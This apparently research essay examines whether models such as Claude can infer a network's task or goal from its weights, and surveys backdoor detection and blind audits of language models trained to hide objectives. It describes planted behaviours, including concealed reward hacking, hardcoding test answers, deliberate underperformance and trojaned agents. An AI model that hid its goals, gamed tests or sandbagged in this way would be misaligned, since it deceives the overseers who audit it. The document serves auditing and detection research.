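In the Acrobot network, four of the ten inputs were padding, so their rows should have remained orthogonal to one another, apart from rounding in the printout. Claude counted six inputs in use and concluded the task was Acrobot. Checking every pair of rows in that network would take 45 dot products of 32 terms each, or 1,440 multiplications, which helps explain why such answers took so long without code.

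This argument does rely on reading the weights, and it would work just as well on an unknown game. But it recovers only a fact about the interface, that six inputs were in use. To name the game, Claude still had to match that number to a well-known benchmark it remembered. The argument could not be used to infer the goal of an unknown game with six inputs.

Ahmed gives a related argument for image classifiers, whose weights Claude Opus 5.5 also read. If the three colour channels always carry identical pictures, training changes their weights identically, so matching weights in two channels never end up further apart than they started. The standard starting range limits that gap to 0.385. Claude found no larger gap in two networks trained on grey images and correctly inferred that the images had no colour. However, two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed below the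 limit. A gap above 0.385 would have ruled out grey images, but a smaller gap is consistent with either grey or colour images.

### Why reordering the hidden units proved little

Kundu's reordered copies were meant to test whether Claude's reading depended on how the weights were arranged. The copies computed the same function as the originals, so a sound reading should have given the same answer. Claude was right in 6 of 8 attempts on the Atari copies, near its 70% on the originals. Kundu calls this control close to trivial.

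The small matrix shows why. If we swap hidden units 1 and 3, the first and third entries of every row change places, so row 1 becomes 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5. Its length is still 1.18, and all the dot products and output biases stay the same. Every clue that Claude relied on is unchanged. Each row also keeps its place in the list, which is how Claude can tell which row belongs to byte 99.

Kundu suggests changing what the inputs or outputs mean. For example, an experimenter could shuffle the 128 memory bytes and tell Claude that they are shuffled. The rows for the ball would have the same length but would no longer be at 99 and 101, so the remembered map would be useless. I expect Claude would then fail to identify Pong and Breakout, but would still identify Freeway until the experimenter shuffled the actions as well. Kundu also suggests retraining with a different seed, which would show whether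 a clue belongs to the game or just to one network.

Ahmed ran a test like this on a network that sorts photographs into four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection whose usual order puts the vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly found that these four outputs formed a group, but it named the outputs as if they were in the usual order, so it called three of the vehicle outputs four-legged animals. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. In this single attempt, Claude found the grouping in the weights but took the names from memory.

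The untrained networks were a better control, although they tested something easier. Claude never named a game for any of them. In the control tasks, it recognised them because the usual initialisation method keeps every weight within ±1/√m, where m is the number of inputs to the layer. For a layer with eight inputs, the limit is 0.354, and a trained network usually has weights beyond it.

### Famous games and private settings

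Choosing one of 60 Atari games requires about 5.9 bits of information, while choosing n, the size of the cheese region, for one of the fifteen maze networks requires only 3.9. The game may still be easier to name, because a reader needs only enough clues to recognise a famous game and can then recall its goal, rules and physics, whereas nobody has published a table that connects n to a network's weights.

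A reader can therefore name the game correctly and still be wrong about its goal or rules. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on Breakout but rewards it for keeping the ball in play instead of breaking bricks. The bytes for the ball would probably still have long rows, and a grader who asked only for the game would mark "Breakout" as correct, but anyone who inferred the goal from the name would be wrong. Similarly, a reader who recognised Maze from the corner-seeking mouse's weights would wrongly say that the mouse pursues cheese. Kundu varied only the game or task, so the experiments cannot show whether Claude would notice a change of reward or gravity within a single game or task.

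Familiar names can also lead to a misreading of what the weights reveal. Ahmed trained a network to sort satellite photographs into six kinds of land cover, with 99.57% accuracy. Claude found a feature that responded to green and favoured one output, which was the output for trees. But Claude had concluded with 70% confidence that the network sorted pictures of animals, so it called that output "frog".

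Claude did recover one private number, the number of training updates. Ahmed had stopped some networks after three updates, and Claude estimated that they had taken about three. These networks keep a running record of how much each hidden signal varies. The record starts at 1, and each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the newly measured one. If the signal hardly varies, the record falls to about 0.9³ = 0.729 after three updates, and Claude found values near this. The estimate relied on 90% being the standard setting, but not on a well-known dataset or game. However, the number of updates is a setting of the training procedure, not of an environment.

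A reader could reason the same way about an environment's physics if that physics had a known effect on the weights. The closest example is the MountainCar velocity, whose large weights indicated a small range of speeds. That range was enough to recognise a familiar task, but Claude did not use it to work out the strength of the engine or of gravity. That would require knowing how those settings change the weights, and other choices, such as the length of training, could change them too.

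Size is another obstacle. An Atari network's weights took up about 36,000 tokens. At the same 2.63 tokens per weight, the maze mouse's 3.5 million weights would need about 9.2 million tokens. Even in Ahmed's networks, which have about 125,000 weights each, Claude reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. The maze network's cheese channels are about halfway through, so a similar reading could miss them. The maze network also takes pixels as input and applies the same kernel across the whole picture, so no row in its first layer corresponds to the cheese's position.

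### Networks trained to read other networks

Claude and Astra are general-purpose models, but other researchers have trained networks specifically to read weights. They collected many trained networks, labelled each with some property, and trained another network to predict the label from the weights. Recovering a fixed setting such as n requires this kind of probe, whose training examples are whole networks.

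Research on predicting a network's properties from its weights has mostly dealt with properties other than the game an agent was trained to play. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, says that much of this work has tried to recover training hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and performance on test data. In a 2020 study, simple statistics of the weights accounted for at least 98% of the variation in networks' accuracy. A 2024 study trained a linear classifier on examples of tampering and used it to detect tampered networks.

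In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about much smaller networks. Each of these networks had about 2,000 weights and classified sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The researchers turned each row of a weight matrix into an input for the language model and marked which matrix it came from.

The researchers first trained a language model to calculate what a target network would output. It failed to learn a block of several operations at once, and its accuracy stalled at 45%. A classifier that ignored the block's weights did equally well, because part of the block's input passes straight through to its output. The language model had learned the same shortcut. When ordinary code combined the steps and the language model only had to multiply weights by inputs, accuracy on new networks rose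 to 99%.

For the second stage, Kabra and colleagues trained a reader on about 4,400 networks with harmless peculiarities, such as dead units or enlarged weights. They then tested it on networks with backdoors, which were absent from its training data. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a chosen token trigger a chosen output. The chance that the reader rated a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one was 0.93 for one common kind of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At a threshold that caught 94% of the common kind, it also flagged 20% of clean networks.

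None of its 17 questions concerns an environment, a goal or a transition rule. They cover, for example, whether the network has dead units, how accurate it is, and whether it has learned a shortcut for a particular input. A backdoor is a little like a hidden goal, since someone chose it and trained it into the weights, but the reader reports only that something looks unusual, without identifying the trigger or the output. Kabra and colleagues say the reader detects statistical traces of backdoors, not the mechanism itself.

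No published model that takes a network's weights as input seems to predict an environment setting, such as the reward's location or the strength of gravity. The fifteen maze networks would be too few to train such a model to predict n, and each has over a thousand times as many weights as Kabra and colleagues' target networks. Someone would also have to choose n as the label, as with any probe.

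Kabra and colleagues' design partly gets around this, because they trained on one set of properties and tested on another. A reader trained on agents with known differences in reward and friction could be tested on agents that differ only in gravity, a property it wasn't trained on. It might at least detect that two groups of agents came from different environments, but to identify gravity as the difference, it would still need some link between the weights and how things fall.

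## Blind audits of language models, and a comparable test for game agents

When Claude named an Atari game from a network's weights, it could draw on published information about the game. Audits of language models mostly remove this help, because experimenters train a behaviour of their own choosing into a model, keep the behaviour secret, and ask people or programs to find it. Olah's team did much the same with image classifiers.

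### Three teams out of four

In the best-known case, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers) and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective and three found it.

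The count of three out of four doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped. At least two of the study's techniques use only the model's text. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other has it continue plain text outside any conversation. Both can bring out things the model has learned not to reveal as an assistant. Nobody knows, also, how often a team would have guessed reward hacking by chance, without examining the model.

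People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore built an automated investigator, which they describe in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. It could chat with the model, search data and use tools that read the model's internals. It solved the same game in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

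### Internals against plain questioning

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on sample conversations showing the behaviour and half on invented documents describing it. They then used either a milder or a stricter form of further training to teach every model not to reveal its behaviour.

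The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of tool and target 16 times.

| Tool added to chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
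| Writing the user's messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They worked best on the models that had learned the behaviour from documents. Having these models continue plain text revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs, probably because they wrote something like their training documents. An auditor who succeeds this way has recovered training data from the model's output.

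Tools that read a model's internals helped the investigator on some targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. The rate hardly changed for models trained on conversations, and the investigator did slightly worse with these tools on models given the stricter training.

One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one model, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. The count was 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to AI governance, and 14 with activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words). But two of the text-only tools reached 15.

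The investigator also failed to use good evidence, since thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than checking one. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In some comparisons, other methods do better than questioning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared activations before and after extra training, which identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than prompt-based methods did. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), text alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

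*Pando* (2026) points out that a tool that reads a model's internals can look useful because it prompts the model better. In its tests, experimenters trained a language model to follow a randomly drawn decision tree and controlled whether the model explained its decisions honestly, misleadingly or not at all. Every method got the same questions and answers. When the explanations were honest, prompting did at least as well as every method that read internals.

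*How to train your model organism* audited 163 models with planted biases. The more often a model's output stated its bias, the more often questioning alone recovered it (correlation of 0.79). All three tools that read the models' internals helped the investigator find racial biases, but steering made age biases harder to find.

These numbers also depend on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that tests on models trained to have a narrow quirk tend to overstate how well methods that read internals work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with ones that arise naturally.

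### What carries over to game agents

An auditor can't ask a maze agent about its goal, but can put it in a maze with two objects and see where it goes. The agent has no way to give a misleading explanation. Behavioural tests are therefore a strong alternative to any tool that reads internals, as questioning was for language models, so an audit of agents needs a comparison group of auditors who see only behaviour.

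Several of the tools depend on language models producing words. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer, which turns them into likely next words. Doing the same to a maze agent would give moves such as "up" or "right". A sparse autoencoder can still find features in an agent, but those features are unlabeled.

Other tools require an earlier version of the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one that subtracts the original weights from the retrained ones and keeps only the main direction of the difference, where planted behaviours are concentrated. Most game agents start from random weights, so they have no competent earlier version to subtract. Brown and Young's two-stage agents are an exception, because each began its second stage as a copy of a one-stage agent.

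Audits of game agents are much easier to score than audits of language models. Sheshadri and colleagues needed a language model to judge whether a guess matched the hidden behaviour, and their targets may also have had quirks that nobody planted. In a generated maze, experimenters can draw the goal at random from a list, score each guess exactly and train new agents for the next auditor.

### People who judged agents without knowing their rewards

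In earlier tests, people who did not know an agent's reward tried to work out what it valued. The closest example is *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022). They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway and three to play Ms. Pac-Man, and varied how much reward each agent received for things such as speeding up or changing lanes.

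These agents calculated a separate action-value Q_c for each type of reward c, and chose the action with the largest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Some participants saw short videos of an agent. Others saw still images with bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from an action. For example, a tall speed bar and a short lane-change bar for "faster" meant that the agent expected most of its reward from speed. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent.

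After exclusions, there were 127 participants for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. The bars improved participants' average scores in both games. One highway agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars recognized that speed was its top priority 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the pictures. Those who saw videos did so only 18% or 26% of the time, below the 33% expected from random answers. Even with bars, few people recognized that one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents prioritized eating ghosts over eating ordinary pills.

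The Ms. Pac-Man result partly depends on how Septon and colleagues set the correct answers. They decided what each agent preferred by watching it play and looking at its action-values, the same numbers the bars display. One agent preferred ordinary pills (reward 1 each) to ghosts (reward at least 20) because the maze is full of pills. The correct answer was therefore the goal the agent pursued, and someone who correctly named the most valuable reward would have been marked wrong.

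Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that don't need a specially built agent in *GANterfactual-RL*. They trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent on the game's normal scoring, one that was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one that earned a point for every step it survived. Participants saw five game pictures per agent, with the move the agent chose in each. Two of the three participant groups also saw altered pictures meant to show what would have made the agent move differently. If a ghost disappears from the altered picture and the agent turns towards a pill, the agent was probably avoiding the ghost.

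Participants then chose up to two of six objects as most important to the agent. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, but Pac-Man did not count as a wrong choice.

| What participants saw | Participants | Average points out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Game pictures and moves | 30 | 0.80 |
| Also altered pictures made using the agent's internals | 28 | 1.18 |
| Also altered pictures made using only the agent's choices | 23 | 1.65 |

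Picking one or two objects at random would earn about 0.3 points. The best explanations came from behaviour alone, as they did in *AuditBench*, but the comparison is between two particular methods. The method that used internals was also less effective, as its pictures changed the Ms. Pac-Man agents' moves in only 20% to 28% of cases, compared with 46% to 59% for the other method. Better understanding did not help participants choose which agent should play for them to get a high score or a long game.

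Saliency maps have had mixed results. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), participants judged a Breakout agent that had come to rely on a few hint pixels. From ordinary video, 67.7% thought it was mainly attending to the ball, while the same share said it was attending to the hint pixels when shown saliency maps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people on an agent in a simple strategy game. Neither saliency maps nor reward bars alone significantly improved their understanding over the control group's, but the two together did.

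None of these participants were told the rewards, but they were given pictures of a game whose rules they knew, and usually a list of possible answers. Four searches of one preprint server found no study that gave people an agent's raw activations or weights and asked them to name its goal or physics when they hadn't been told either. Such a short search could easily have missed a blog post or a paper published elsewhere.

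### A program that reads agents' weights

TrojAI, a research programme funded by the US government, runs contests in which some networks contain a backdoor. Contestants train a detector on labelled networks, and the organisers score it on others whose labels they withhold. Two rounds tested detectors on the raw weights of reinforcement-learning agents, although the detectors only had to determine whether someone had tampered with the agent.

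Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treated each agent as a list of weights. They kept the 1,000 weights that best separated tampered agents from clean ones and fitted a logistic regression to them. In the first agent round, with 238 labelled agents, the detector almost always ranked a tampered agent above a clean one. In the second, with 222, it did so 89% of the time.

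The detector's ranking in the second round was better than its probability estimates, which had an average log loss of 0.69, about the same as answering "50%" every time.

The method generally needed about 50 labelled networks of the same design, and it failed in a round on object detection where the test networks differed from the training ones. The label doesn't have to be "tampered", so researchers could try to predict an agent's training goal in the same way. This would test whether the weights contain the goal, but a person with no labelled agents would still have to find it.

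### An illustrative test with twelve goals

The following test, which nobody has run, illustrates how researchers could measure blind reading with Brown and Young's mazes, where the goal is one of twelve coloured shapes.

1. *Random assignment.* The organisers draw a goal for each of 20 agents, independently and with equal probability, and train each agent from a new random seed. They can't use the existing agents because Brown and Young have released their data. At 3 million steps per agent, training takes 60 million steps in all, less than a third of what one maze mouse needed.

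2. *Competence check.* Each agent must reach its training goal in at least 90% of new mazes where a path exists. If one fails, the organisers train a replacement on the same goal. Drawing a new goal instead would make hard goals rarer and give the auditors a clue.

3. *Disclosed materials.* All auditors receive the rules of the maze, the list of twelve goals and the meaning of the inputs and outputs. They need to know which input grid is red, for example, because otherwise even a perfect reading of the weights couldn't supply the name of a colour.

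4. *Separate groups.* The behaviour-only group sees recordings of each agent in ten mazes. A second group gets the same recordings plus the weights and activations. A third gets only the weights, with the output layer removed so that the auditors can't simply run the agent in mazes of their own.

5. *Sealed answers.* Each auditor names one training goal and one pursued goal for every agent before anyone reveals a label.

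With unlimited mazes, the behaviour-only group could test every pair of objects and would probably name most goals, so access to the internals could add little. Ten mazes with randomly chosen objects should leave some doubt about the goal. The first two groups see the same recordings, so any difference between their scores must come from the internals or from the auditors. The organisers should therefore assign auditors to groups at random and use several in each.

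The organisers would find each agent's pursued goal by repeating Brown and Young's pairwise tests, which take 27,600 episodes per agent. Agents whose training goal and pursued goal differ are the most informative, because with the others the organisers can't tell which of the two an auditor has read.

An auditor who learns nothing has a 1 in 12 chance of naming each training goal. This is true even of someone who answers "red cross" every time, because the organisers drew the goals evenly and independently. The probability of exactly k correct answers out of 20 is

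P(k) = C(20, k) · (1/12)^k · (11/12)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from 20. The average is 20/12, or about 1.7 correct answers.

| Correct answers | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.230 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

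An auditor guessing at random would get five or more answers right in about one test in 46, so five is a reasonable pass mark for one auditor. If six auditors took the test and the organisers reported only the best score, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be about 12%, so the organisers should say in advance which score counts. They should also allow only one guess per agent. *AuditBench* allows ten, and ten different guesses in this test would include the right goal five times in six.

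A score below five would not prove that an auditor had read nothing. An auditor who could identify a quarter of the goals, three times the chance rate, would still score below five about 41% of the time. At a true rate of 40%, that falls to about 5%. More agents would make the test more sensitive, and they take little compute to train. The organisers could also score colour and shape separately, with chance rates of 1 in 3 and 1 in 4, in case auditors can read one from the weights but not the other.

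The table doesn't apply to pursued goals, because agents probably favour some objects more often than others. If eight of the 20 agents preferred blue crosses, an auditor who always answered "blue cross" would get eight right without examining any of them. The organisers can correct for this by shuffling the auditor's answers among the agents thousands of times and counting how often a shuffled set scores at least as well as the real one. If every answer is the same, every shuffle also scores eight, so the score is no evidence that the auditor can identify an agent's goal.
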